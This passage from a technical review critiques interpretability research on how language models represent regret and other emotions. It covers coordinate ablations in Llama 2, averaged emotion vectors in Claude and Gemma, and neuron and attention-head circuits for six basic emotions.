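The version published in July 2026, *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), corrects this by using the magnitude of each value, so that every ratio lies between 0 and 1. It also sets the cutoff at one standard deviation instead of a small fraction of one. Its validation is modest. Removing the 426 image-dominated features lowered accuracy on an image task from 77.6% to 75.0%, while removing 426 random features lowered it to 75.7%.

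Taking magnitudes would not fully fix RDS. A coordinate with r = 0.30 and n = −0.30 distinguishes the two examples perfectly, but its corrected ratio is 0.5, so it would look neutral. The ratios also depend on how examples are paired. In the original setting, every picture came with its own caption, but it is unclear how Cui and colleagues matched regret examples with non-regret ones.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) uses a simpler measure that requires neither pairs nor positive values. It ranks coordinates by the absolute difference between their class averages. A coordinate with averages of 0.30 and −0.29 scores 0.59, so it sensibly ranks above one with averages of 0.30 and 0.10, which scores 0.20.

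### Overwriting the groups

Cui and colleagues tested what the groups contribute by setting all the coordinates in one or two of them to −1 and measuring the probe's accuracy again. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen coordinates. This table combines their results.

| Coordinates overwritten | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 98.1% | 93.7% | 99.6% |
| Non-regret | 96.9% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
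| Dual | 95.9% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Regret and non-regret | 62.0% | 63.2% | 99.6% |
| Random, same number | 98.1% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Regret and dual | 57.7% | 90.3% | 49.3% |
| Random, same number | 98.2% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Non-regret and dual | 98.0% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Random, same number | 98.1% | 97.3% | 99.7% |

Overwriting a single group does little. Overwriting the regret group together with another group does a lot of damage in four of the six cases. GIC expresses this by dividing the accuracy after a joint intervention by the average accuracy after the separate ones. For the regret and dual groups of the 7B model:

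GIC = 57.7 / ((98.1 + 95.9) / 2) = 57.7 / 97.0 ≈ 0.59

A GIC value below 1 doesn't show that the joint effect exceeds what the separate effects would predict, although the researchers interpret it that way. Suppose a probe starts at 100% accuracy, and overwriting either of two groups lowers that by 10 points. If the groups don't interact, overwriting both lowers it by 20 points, and GIC is 80 / 90 ≈ 0.89. A proper test would compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. The large drops in the table would easily pass this test. The 7B model lost about 40 points, while the separate losses would predict only a few. So the accuracy figures do show an interaction, even though GIC is a poor measure of it.

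The random controls are the strongest part of the researchers' case. In the 70B model, they overwrote a random 7,889 of the 8,192 coordinates, and the probe still classified 99.7% of the examples correctly from the remaining 303. Overwriting the 7,889 regret and dual coordinates instead reduced its accuracy to 49.3%. The number of overwritten coordinates can't explain that difference, so the sorting must have captured something the probe relies on.

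They also point to consistency across model sizes. In all three models, overwriting the regret and dual groups together hurts the probe more than the random control does, while overwriting the non-regret and dual groups together is nearly harmless. Finally, they cite the separation of the scores, but this adds little because cutting any set of varying scores above and below its mean produces groups with high and low scores.

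### Composition or redundancy

"Compositional" suggests that the probe needs the regret and dual coordinates together. Rearranging the same results by which group the researchers left intact helps check this.

| Only group left intact | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 98.0% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Dual | 62.0% | 63.2% | 99.6% |
| Non-regret | 57.7% | 90.3% | 49.3% |

In every model, the regret coordinates alone are enough to detect regret. In the 70B model, the probe still works with only 557 regret coordinates when the other 7,635 coordinates are all set to −1. This contradicts the idea that regret detection depends on regret and dual coordinates working together. But the regret group isn't necessary, since overwriting it alone leaves accuracy at 93.7% or more.

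Redundancy explains this better than composition. If several places hold the same information, removing one copy does little, and accuracy falls only when the last good copy is removed. The random controls also suggest redundancy, since a few hundred arbitrary coordinates are enough to classify nearly every example. This is unsurprising if the probe only has to recognise a single word.

The probes' errors in these collapses also fit poorly with a regret signal that disappears. If a probe lost the coordinates that encode regret, one would expect it to start missing regret. But when the regret and non-regret groups were overwritten in the 7B model, the probe still detected every regret example and also classified about two thirds of the others as regret. In the 13B model, the same intervention made the probe miss three quarters of the regret examples. Overwriting the regret and dual groups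 made the 7B and 70B probes classify every example as non-regret, while the 13B probe detected all the regret examples but produced more false positives.

A probe that gives the same answer for every example has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the test set, which accounts for the 57.7% and the 49.3%. The paper's headline degradation of "up to 50.7%" is therefore just the share of regret examples in the 70B model's test set (100 minus 49.3).

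### What setting a coordinate to −1 does

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) names two possible effects of overwriting a value. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts information that is false or that conflicts with the rest of the input in a way that never occurred in training. To learn how important a component is, an experimenter should measure deletion and minimize spoofing.

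A toy probe with six coordinates illustrates how −1 can give a misleading result. The probe adds the first three coordinates, subtracts the last three, and classifies the example as regret if the total is positive. In a regret example, the first three are 0.2 and the last three are −0.2, so the total is 1.2. In a non-regret example, the signs are reversed and the total is −1.2.

| Overwriting | Total for regret | Total for non-regret | Probe's answers |
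|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | −1.2 | Both correct |
| Coordinates 1 and 4 set to −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Both correct |
| Coordinates 1 and 2 set to −1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | Always "no regret" |
| Coordinates 1 and 2 set to 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Both correct |

Each intervention deletes two coordinates, and the remaining four always contain enough information to tell the examples apart. Setting coordinates 1 and 2 to −1 fails only because both changes shift the total in the same direction, whereas the shifts from coordinates 1 and 4 cancel.

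Something similar could explain the results for Llama 2. Random coordinates have a mixture of positive and negative weights in the probe, so their effects on its output mostly cancel, however many the researchers overwrite. Coordinates selected by their relation to the classes are more likely to shift the output in one direction. This is only a possible explanation, because the real probe is nonlinear and the RDS groups are messy, but it would account for why the answers are one-sided and why their direction changes between models. It also means that the random controls are good at ruling out an effect of the number of coordinates alone, but don't rule out spoofing.

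There is evidence that the choice of replacement value matters a great deal. Li and Janson studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". They replaced the output of one component at a time with zero, with its average, or with the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the average. The rest of the damage was spoofing, meaning that it came from the inserted value rather than from the loss of the component's information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) set components to zero, then reran its main experiments with averages because zero is an arbitrary value for a model.

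Cui and colleagues give no reason for choosing −1 and report no other value. With little extra work, they could check the result by overwriting each coordinate with its average over the dataset instead. They could also train a new probe on the overwritten states, since it would learn to ignore coordinates that are always −1.

### The choice of threshold

The groups also depend on τ, and an appendix reports results for values from 0.01 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01. The pattern holds only from 0.01 to 0.06 for the 7B model, from 0.01 to 0.02 for the 13B model, and from 0.01 to 0.07 for the 70B model. The main results use 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, which all fall within these ranges. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose these values. If they chose them after seeing where the effect appeared, the effect is less robust than the main results suggest.

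The 13B model is the most worrying case. At thresholds from 0.03 to 0.35, overwriting random coordinates, in the same number as the regret and dual groups, also badly damaged the probe's performance. If the researchers had used the 7B model's threshold of 0.05 for the 13B model too, their control would have failed. They interpret this to mean that the 13B model's coordinates depend more on one another. It may just as well mean that a raised threshold leaves too few coordinates untouched for the probe to work.

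According to the caption to the same analysis, overwriting the non-regret and dual groups in the 70B model has a significant effect between 0.03 and 0.07. But in the main results, overwriting these two groups is the harmless combination at 0.03, with an accuracy of 99.2%. One of the two descriptions is probably a mistake.

### Claims about model size

Cui and colleagues argue that larger models process regret in a more integrated way, citing a fall in GIC for the regret and dual groups from 0.945 in the 13B model to 0.494 in the 70B model. But GIC is 0.594 in the 7B model, so it doesn't fall steadily with size. For the regret and non-regret groups, GIC is 0.635, 0.661 and 0.998 in the 7B, 13B and 70B models, so the largest model shows practically no interaction between these groups.

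Their other evidence comes from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. They averaged the activations in each group, sorted the averages into bins, and computed a normalised score for each pair of groups.

| Groups | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and dual | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| Regret and non-regret | 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.066 |
| Non-regret and dual | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.047 |

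The value for regret and dual rises with model size by a factor of almost five, but the value for non-regret and dual rises by a factor of almost seven, so the increase isn't specific to regret. The values also don't predict which interventions do damage. The 7B model has a value of only 0.015 for regret and dual, yet its probe's performance collapsed when the researchers overwrote both groups of neurons. The 70B model has a value of 0.066 for regret and non-regret, yet overwriting both groups barely affected its probe's performance.

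The 13B model's probe is also slightly less accurate than the 7B model's. The researchers suggest that complex abilities may require both enough parameters and sufficiently mature "architectural integration", and cautiously compare this to brain development. The difference may instead come from the data, since each model wrote its own answers and each probe therefore had a different dataset. The 13B probe correctly rejected exactly 94.8% of the non-regret examples in all six of the reported layers from layer 11 upwards, which suggests that it misclassified the same few examples each time. If so, the data is a more likely cause than the model's architectural integration. The researchers acknowledge that three model sizes are too few to establish a scaling pattern.

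### From the probe to the model

The paper concludes that the interventions "substantially impact regret expression" and confirm the causal role of the regret neurons. The experiments don't test this. The researchers changed saved hidden states and gave them to the probe, so the results are causal only in the sense that changing the probe's input changes its output. Llama 2 wrote no new text after the change, so its expression of regret could not have been affected.

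*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a model may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Antverg and Belinkov found this for individual coordinates, whose usefulness to a probe was a poor guide to their role in the model. They compared three ways of ranking coordinates by their relevance to grammatical properties such as number and tense, using 156 combinations of language, property and layer in a multilingual model. In about half of these, one type of probe with a random or even reversed ranking could beat another type that used its own best ranking. When they changed the top-ranked coordinates inside the model, the ranking by difference in averages was better than the other two at picking coordinates that the model used, although it hadn't been the best for the probes.

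The choice of the last layer weakens the causal claim further. The model computes the hidden state at "regret" only after it has written that word. Because no later layer uses the last layer's state, it serves only to select the next token, such as "my" in "I regret my initial answer". Even if the 883 coordinates in the 7B model encoded regret perfectly, their values at "regret" could not have caused Llama 2 to write that word.

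To look for such a reason, researchers would have to intervene at a token before the word appears and let the model continue writing. They could then compare how often it acknowledges its mistake when they replace the regret coordinates with their averages and when they replace random coordinates with theirs.

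## Deriving emotion directions by averaging activations

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion directions by averaging Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states over whole passages about an emotion, whereas Cui and colleagues looked for regret in single coordinates at a single word. Sofroniew and colleagues' 171 emotion words include "regretful", "remorseful", "guilty", "ashamed" and "sorry", so their method produced a vector for regret and for each of several emotions easily confused with it. There is good evidence that such vectors capture broad differences between emotions, but much less about regret in particular.

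### From stories to vectors

The vectors come from the stories that Claude wrote without naming the emotion, 1,200 for each emotion word. All the words share the same 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a parent who finds an old letter they never sent. The researchers ran the stories through Claude and computed the vectors in four steps:

1. Average the hidden states within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
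2. Average the results over the 1,200 stories for emotion e. This gives m(e).
3. Subtract the mean over all 171 emotions.
4. Remove the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most.

In symbols, the last two steps are:

v(e) = m(e) − (1/171) Σ m(e′), summed over all emotions e′

w(e) = v(e) − Σ (v(e) · pₖ) pₖ, summed over k = 1, …, K

Here p₁, p₂, and so on are the principal components of the hidden states of neutral text. The first, p₁, is the direction of length 1 along which those states vary most, and each later one is the direction at right angles to all earlier ones with the most remaining variation. The researchers used enough components to explain 50% of the variance. Their neutral texts were matter-of-fact dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

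Averaging reduces the effect of incidental detail. If the stories varied independently, random variation in the mean would shrink by a factor of √1,200, or about 35. Shared topics such as fences and letters contribute about equally to every m(e), so step 3 subtracts them. The resulting direction reflects systematic differences between the stories for one emotion and the stories for the others. Ideally the difference is the emotion, but it could also be a habit of the writer. For example, if Claude's regretful characters usually look at old photographs, averaging more stories won't remove the photographs from the direction.

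### A three-number example

Suppose that hidden states had only three coordinates, and that there were only three emotions. Their overall mean is (2, 1, 1).

| Emotion | Mean over its stories | After subtracting the overall mean | After projecting out the third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regretful | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Guilty | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Joyful | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 0, −1) | (−2, 0, 0) |

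The second coordinate is the same for all three emotions, so the subtraction removes it. It also spreads the vectors out. The cosine similarity of regretful and guilty falls from 0.97 to 0.71:

(1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0) / (√2 × 1) ≈ 0.71

For regretful and joyful it falls from 0.27 to −0.95, so the two now point in nearly opposite directions.

If neutral text varies mostly along the third axis, step 4 removes that axis, and the regretful and guilty directions become identical because nothing else distinguished them. This is a risk for regret because comparing what happened with an unchosen alternative isn't emotional in itself. A neutral dialogue about which of two train routes is faster also compares alternatives, so step 4 could remove part of what makes regret different from guilt.

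Sofroniew and colleagues report that the cleaning reduced token-to-token noise and that their qualitative findings also hold for the raw vectors. In his replication on Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that cleaning removed 18% of the variance and slightly raised the correlation with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, from 0.68 to 0.72. But this correlation could rise even if the cleaning erased a fine distinction between emotions. Hollowell has released both the raw and the cleaned vectors, so anyone could compare the cosine similarity of "regretful" and "guilty" before and after cleaning.

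### Testing individual vectors

One quick test is to multiply a vector by the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into next-token scores, and see which tokens score highest. For "guilty", the top five are "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". The stories avoid the emotion word, so this result is hard to attribute to the word's presence in the data, which was a possible explanation in the regret study.

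The result is weaker in Gemma. Hollowell found "guilt" at the top of the list for "guilty", but the next four tokens included a French word ending and an uncommon Korean syllable. Some of this noise is expected, because Gemma's vocabulary covers many languages and the vector was not made to match any particular token.

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote twelve user messages that each imply an emotion without naming it, and read the hidden state at the colon after "Assistant". In the message for "guilty", the user forgot their mother's birthday, and she found out they had been at a party instead of calling her. Each emotion's vector generally responded most to the message written for that emotion.

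This test is fairly easy, because the twelve emotions are as different as calm and angry, and some messages contain strong hints (the birthday message ends with "I feel terrible"). The birthday message would fit "regretful" just as well as "guilty", so a good result doesn't show that the vectors for the two emotions are distinguishable in practice.

Hollowell tried the same messages on Gemma, and the vector with the highest projection was the wrong one in all twelve cases. Some vectors had high projections whatever the message. After he corrected for this, the right vector was among the top 15 every time. He chose the correction after seeing the first result, though, and treats the corrected result only as a clue. He also read the hidden state at the end of the user's message, where the signal was weaker in Claude too.

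The painkiller test is more convincing. The two messages about Tylenol differ only in the dose, so a detector of alarming words would give the same result for both. Projections onto "terrified" show no clear difference in Claude's early layers, but in later layers they differ markedly at the colon before the reply. The user sounds happy in both cases, so the signal can't simply be a copy of the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation, which seems right. But this is a test of fear, and the difference between a safe dose and a potentially fatal one is much starker than the difference between regret and guilt.

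### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues found similar dimensions in the principal components of the 171 vectors. The first component explains 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains 15% and has words like "outraged" and "playful" at one end and "serene" at the other. For the 45 words that also appear in a 1977 study of human ratings, the first component correlates with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

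These two components leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Regret, guilt and shame are all unpleasant and probably don't differ much in intensity, so most of what distinguishes them should be in that remainder.

The researchers treat the geometry as a sanity check and don't consider it very surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into vectors, might reveal similar structure when applied to the stories "or even to the emotion words themselves".

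Hollowell then tested something close to this by applying the same averaging, subtraction and cleaning to the stories' token embeddings, the lists of numbers Gemma assigns to tokens before any layer processes them.

| Measure | Starting lists only | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
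| Cosine of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The starting lists contain no information about word order or context, so much of the geometry comes from the different words used to write about frightened and happy characters. Arousal is the exception, because the layers have to compute most of it. A tidy map of emotions is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the stories, and the painkiller test is stronger evidence.

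Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, built such a map using classifiers instead of averaged emotion vectors. They gave models Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions, and trained a separate classifier on the hidden states for each pair of emotions. They used each classifier's accuracy as the distance between its two emotions, so emotions that are hard to tell apart end up close together. The map is V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Human ratings have a similar shape, because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense.

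The maps matched human ratings significantly better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B. Straight directions only approximate the V shape, but Choi and Weber found the curvature modest and consider the approximation workable. However, they built the maps only from comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, which were between 14% and 21% of comments across the three models. The maps may therefore look tidier than they would for typical text.

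### Valence replicates better than arousal

Two replications followed the method of averaging over stories closely enough for a direct comparison.

| Model | Who wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Hollowell) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B (van der Ben and colleagues) | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
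| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (van der Ben and colleagues) | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The value for each of the two smaller models is the highest from any layer, which inflates it somewhat, and is based on a different set of human ratings. Valence still clearly replicates, appearing in models from three developers and with only nine stories per emotion in the smaller models.

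Arousal is less reliable. In both smaller models, the correlation depends heavily on which model wrote the stories, perhaps because Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. Hollowell doesn't count his value of 0.67 as a replication, even though it nearly matches the original result. When he repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. The correlation also changes sign repeatedly in the layers before layer 27.

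The best layer also differs between models. In Claude, the similarities between the vectors are fairly stable from the early-middle layers onwards. In Apertus-8B, the first component has almost no correlation with valence until about halfway through the model. Van der Ben and colleagues found that when Gemma-4-E4B read stories written by Apertus, the correlation peaked before the middle layers and collapsed within a few layers. A researcher who followed the Claude study and used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model could miss the correlation in Gemma.

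### Subtracting the wrong mean

Jeong (2026) is more negative in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, concluding that the Claude method "does not produce valence-organized emotion spaces" in small models, perhaps because they lack the capacity. Jeong derived vectors for 20 emotions from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The cosine between vectors for opposite emotions was not negative in any model, and the lowest value for "happy" and "sad" was 0.32.

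But his formula subtracts the mean of neutral text, whereas the one used on Claude subtracts the mean over the emotions. If neutral text in the three-number example has the mean (−1, 1, 0), regretful becomes (4, 0, 2) and joyful becomes (1, 0, 0), with a cosine of 0.89 instead of −0.95. The two vectors point in similar directions because both contain whatever distinguishes emotional stories from neutral text.

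Subtracting the mean over emotions makes such a result impossible for a whole set of vectors. After the subtraction, the n vectors add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and their average pairwise cosine is c, the squared length of their sum is

n + n(n − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(n − 1)

For 20 emotions, c is about −0.05. Unequal lengths change this a little, but Jeong's averages range from 0.36 to 0.67, so his vectors must still have a large component in common. His result therefore provides little evidence about the Claude method or about whether small models distinguish pleasant from unpleasant emotions. The results for Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B suggest that small models do make this distinction.

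Jeong's comparison of two ways to collect hidden states is more useful. In all seven models where he tried both, the emotion vectors were more distinct when the model wrote a story than when it read a prepared passage. But he used ten stories and only three passages per emotion, and he collected the hidden states at different positions in the stories than in the passages, so writing may not be the cause of the difference. The reported effect size of −107.5 is also misleading because it comes from leaving out one story or passage at a time in a single model, which mostly measures how little each omission changes the average.

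Jeong also found that the middle layers worked best. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model with 24 layers, the average cosine was 0.96 at layer 6, 0.36 at layer 12, 0.41 at layer 18 and 0.93 at layer 24. He suggests that this U-shaped pattern holds across architectures, but four layers of one model are weak evidence for that.

### Using one dataset's vectors on another

If a vector captures an emotion and not the habits of one set of texts, it should also work on other texts. *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) tests this for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. It derives vectors from differences between pairs of scenarios written by a language model, then applies them to descriptions of events, everyday dialogues and tweets. Each trial compares a text that expresses the vector's emotion with one that expresses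 another, and counts as correct if the first text has the higher projection onto the vector, so guessing would score 50%.

These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, each from its best layer:

| Texts | Emotion | Vector from the same dataset | Vector from the generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Anger | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Events | Sadness | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Dialogues | Fear | 97.8% | 95.6% |
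| Dialogues | Surprise | 70.5% | 77.0% |
| Tweets | Fear | 72.5% | 77.5% |

The borrowed vectors do about as well as the native ones, and sometimes better. The results for Gemma-2-9B are similar. In that model's early layers, vectors for the same emotion from different datasets can point in opposite directions, but they become similar from the middle layers onwards. This is good evidence that the later layers represent basic emotions consistently.

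These directions might instead represent the word the model is about to output. The prompt asked the model to infer the emotion, and the researchers read the hidden state at the last token, just before the model would answer. A direction for the next word being "anger" would transfer between datasets just as well. In a related experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the last layer identified the emotion of 54% of tweets without an instruction and 79% with one. Maheswaran and Desarkar explain that an instruction keeps the emotion in the late layers because the model needs it to predict the next token. The Claude vectors are less open to this objection because the stories don't include a request for a label.

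A model that can identify the emotion in a simple text may still fail to identify it in a complicated one. On harder scenarios with six possible answers, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 26.5% of the time, and 42.5% when it reasoned step by step first. Maheswaran and Desarkar also warn that the directions for finer-grained emotions may be less clear than those for the basic six, because finer-grained emotions overlap.

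### Where the regret words fall

Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their emotion vectors into ten clusters using k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. Their appendix lists "regretful", "remorseful", "guilty", "ashamed" and "sorry" in a cluster of 32 words that Claude named "Despair and Shame". The cluster also contains "lonely", "nostalgic", "jealous" and "infatuated". This placement is sensible, but it shows only that the vector for "regretful" resembles those for sadness and guilt more than those for anger or fear.

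In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that roughly the same region splits into one cluster for guilt and self-reproach and another for low mood. That distinction would be more useful for regret, but the cluster boundaries change with the random starting point. Agreement between runs averages 0.69, where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means chance-level agreement.

Apart from its cluster, there is little evidence about the "regretful" vector itself. The lists of top tokens, the messages that imply an emotion and the published sample stories all cover the same twelve emotions, of which only "guilty" is close to regret. The chart of similarities between all 171 vectors includes the pair "regretful" and "guilty", but it labels only some of its rows and columns. The main evidence for the "regretful" vector is therefore that it comes from the same procedure and the same number of stories as the vectors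 that passed the tests. It probably captures something unpleasant and self-critical, but it is unclear whether it captures regret specifically.

Vectors for similar emotions can respond to much of the same text. For each of 16 fear words, Hollowell collected the 20 passages from ordinary documents that most activated the word's vector in Gemma. The 320 passages had only 72 different peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. This overlap is harmless for near-synonyms, but a "regretful" vector that behaved like the "guilty" one would not separate regret from guilt, and someone can regret taking the slower train without feeling guilty about it.

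More recently, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) used averaging to derive vectors for 48 emotions, including regret, guilt, shame and disappointment, as a comparison for its vectors of mathematical concepts. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the texts as diary entries, letters, dialogues and monologues as well as stories, which makes the vectors less dependent on the style of one genre. The researchers also discarded any text that named its emotion. However, cosine similarity is the same in both directions whatever texts are used, so it can show that regret and guilt are close, but not that guilt usually involves regret while regret often occurs without guilt.

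## Neurons, attention heads and distributed codes for emotion

An emotion direction spans thousands of coordinates, and finding one doesn't show which parts of the model produce it. A few neurons or attention heads might produce most of it, or nearly the whole network might contribute. The Llama 2 coordinate groups don't answer this for regret, because Cui and colleagues altered only saved hidden states. Other researchers have switched off or strengthened units in running models and found small groups that strongly influence emotional tone, but it is much less clear that any emotion depends on such a group.

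### Eliciting six emotions

The most detailed search for such a group is *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, which covers anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 20 neutral scenarios for each of eight everyday domains, such as work and travel. It gave each scenario a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, producing 480 events (8 × 20 × 3), all without emotion words. In one example, someone submits a weekly report, and the manager praises it, notes it, or asks for it again. The same model wrote the test set, another 480 events, to the same instructions, so it contains new examples from the same domain, although the researchers call it "out-of-domain".

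Llama-3.2-3B replied to each event six times, each time with a different instruction, such as "Always reply in anger". GPT-4o-mini judged that about 99% of the replies had the right tone. For each event, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt under each instruction and subtracted the average of the six states from each one. They then averaged each emotion's differences over all events to get a direction for that emotion at each layer.

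A linear probe separated the six emotions perfectly at layer 0, the first of the model's 28 layers. The instruction names the emotion, and the six prompts for an event differ only in that word. The last token is identical in all six, so any difference in its hidden state must have come through attention from the emotion word. Subtracting the average leaves only that difference. The perfect score therefore shows only that a trace of the word has reached the last token, which one layer of attention can easily achieve. It is not evidence that the model recognizes emotion this early.

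Without the subtraction, the hidden states overlap at first and form visible clusters from about layer 9. These clusters are a more plausible place to look for a representation of more than the emotion word. It would be fairer to train a probe on "anger" and test it on "fury", or on an instruction that describes an angry person without naming the emotion. The instruction "Always reply in regret" would have the same lexical confound as the Llama 2 study.

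The directions influence what the model writes. When the researchers removed the instruction and added an emotion's direction at layers 11 to 20, 91.22% of the replies on the test set had the intended tone. But a direction that represented "the instruction asked for anger" would also produce angry replies. The researchers may have found the mechanism for following instructions about tone, which could differ from whatever produces emotional text when no one has asked for it.

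### Ranking neurons and heads

A feed-forward neuron has an activation, which depends on the text, and an output vector, which is fixed. It multiplies the two and adds the result to the residual stream. Its contribution to an emotion direction v is therefore

contribution = activation × (output vector · v)

If v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), a neuron with activation 2 and output vector (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) contributes 2 × 0.26 = 0.52, where 0.26 is the dot product of the output vector and v. A neuron with activation 5 and output vector (0.8, 1, −0.6) contributes nothing, because its output vector is at right angles to v. The researchers averaged these contributions over all successful replies and ranked the neurons in each layer.

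Each layer has several attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers ranked the heads by setting each one's output to zero in turn and measuring how far the projection onto the emotion direction fell.

The researchers tested the rankings by zeroing the top neurons in every layer on the test set, with the emotion instruction still in place. In Llama, zeroing the first two to four neurons per layer caused most of the drop in the projection, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the top attention heads gave a similar curve. They conclude that these components are necessary for emotional expression.

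That conclusion goes too far, because the researchers scored the ablations by the same projection they had used for the ranking. If a neuron contributes 0.52 to a layer's projection, zeroing it necessarily lowers that projection by 0.52. It was not guaranteed, however, that the same neurons would matter for new events or that so few would account for so much of the projection. Showing that these neurons are necessary for expressing anger would require testing whether a model without them writes less angry replies when told to be angry, and the researchers don't report that result.

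The concentration in a few neurons also looks weaker in their second model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. These are the changes in its anger projection:

| Neurons zeroed per layer | Top-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −100 | −0.3 |
| 16 | −397 | −1.3 |
| 128 | −657 | −10 |
| 512 | −837 | −42 |

The ranking clearly identifies relevant neurons, but the top two in each layer account for only 12% of the effect of the top 512. The ranking works less well for Qwen's attention heads. Zeroing one random head per layer lowered the projection by 129, which is more than zeroing the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. Zeroing eight heads per layer lowered it by 434 to 562 when the heads were top-ranked and by 323 when they were random.

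### Assembling a circuit

The researchers then combined neurons and heads from all layers into one "circuit" per emotion. To decide how many to take from each sublayer (attention or feed-forward), they shifted its output slightly towards the emotion and measured how far the final hidden state moved. They allowed 560 neurons and heads in total, an average of ten for each of the 56 sublayers in the model's 28 layers. Every sublayer received a minimum number, and the more influential ones received more.

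Circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many heads (0.454). The researchers infer that neurons are specific to an emotion while heads carry emotional context in general. Some of the difference is expected, though, because a layer has far fewer heads than neurons to choose from.

In the final test, they removed the instruction again and shifted each component in the circuit by the average change the emotion's instruction had caused in it. The table gives the share of test replies with the intended tone, averaged over the six emotions.

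| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 98.96% | 91.7% |
| Steering with the direction | 91.22% | 32.5% |
| Changing the circuit | 99.65% | 66.2% |

The Llama result is impressive, but it is weak evidence that these particular 560 components matter. Almost two thirds of the circuit's lead over steering comes from surprise, where success rose from 68% to 100%. Steering also used ten layers while the circuit used all 28, so the choice of components may not explain all of the lead. The researchers did not shift 560 random components in the same way and judge the replies. They compared chosen and random components only by the projection. Their judge was also lenient, because it saw the target emotion and decided whether the tone matched. A reply that suited both anger and disgust would count for either.

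In Qwen, steering produced anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to safety training that suppresses negative emotions. That explanation fits poorly with the circuit's 100% success for disgust, and the steering settings, which were chosen for Llama, may not suit Qwen. The circuit also produced sad replies to 96% of bad outcomes but only 32% of good ones, so the mechanism depends more on context than the researchers claim.

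### Emotion across most of the network

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about localisation. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral with neutral sentences and versions rewritten to express different emotions. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence and used singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, to find the directions along which the sentences varied most.

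In Llama, the order of the emotions along the first three directions changed little between layers, with average rank correlations of 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80. The researchers also compared the emotions' average positions with those from eight human-written datasets in English and five other languages. The cosine similarities averaged 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the model and language group. Identifying the emotion of a single human-written text was much harder. Linear probes were right only 39% to 47% of the time, though this is above chance.

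Reichman and colleagues tested how well single neurons distinguish each emotion from all the others, using each neuron's highest activation in each text. They called a neuron selective for that emotion if its AUROC was above 0.9. Across the six basic emotions, an average of 75% of the neurons in a layer were selective, ranging from 48% for fear to 98% for sadness. The share was about as high in the first layer as in the last. They conclude that emotion is "distributed and redundant".

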